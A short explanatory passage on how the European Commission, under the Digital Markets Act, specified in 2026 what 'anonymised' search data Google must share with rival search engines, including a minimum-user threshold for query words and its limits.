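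In the most recent case, the Digital Markets Act has required Google to share anonymised search data since March 7, 2024, according to the European Commission (2026). Google chose a privacy method that removed almost every rare search, as PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries from EU rivals* reports. This left the data close to useless for the smaller search engines it was meant to help. No one could tell from the word "anonymised" whether removing those searches was too much protection. A search that only one person has ever typed does not necessarily identify that person (Wolters Kluwer, *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, 2026). It can be harmless, such as a search about removing beetroot stains from old caravan curtains.

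The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google had to do, consulted on a draft in April and adopted its decision on July 16. SCL's *European Commission provides binding guidance to Google under DSA* describes a method with several layers, which the Commission developed with internal and external privacy experts. One layer is a numerical threshold, covered in PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. That article draws on an account by Desfontaines, who advised on the decision and once led a team of anonymisation consultants at Google. The Commission's use of a former Google specialist suggests that few people can do this work.

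The threshold isn't a formal guarantee, because a search combining a common name, a large town and a common illness could contain only words that thousands of people use and still point to one person. The Commission also relies on contracts and audits, which bind the rivals who receive the data. Still, because one word was replaced with a specified method, Google must now give rivals far more detailed data.

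Because the decision was binding, it doesn't show that a clear explanation persuades anyone who is free to ignore it. It also depended on a power in the act that lets the Commission specify measures without first proving a violation or imposing a fine. If the act had contained only the word "anonymised", without this power, the rivals would have had to wait for an infringement case or go to court to find out what the word meant.
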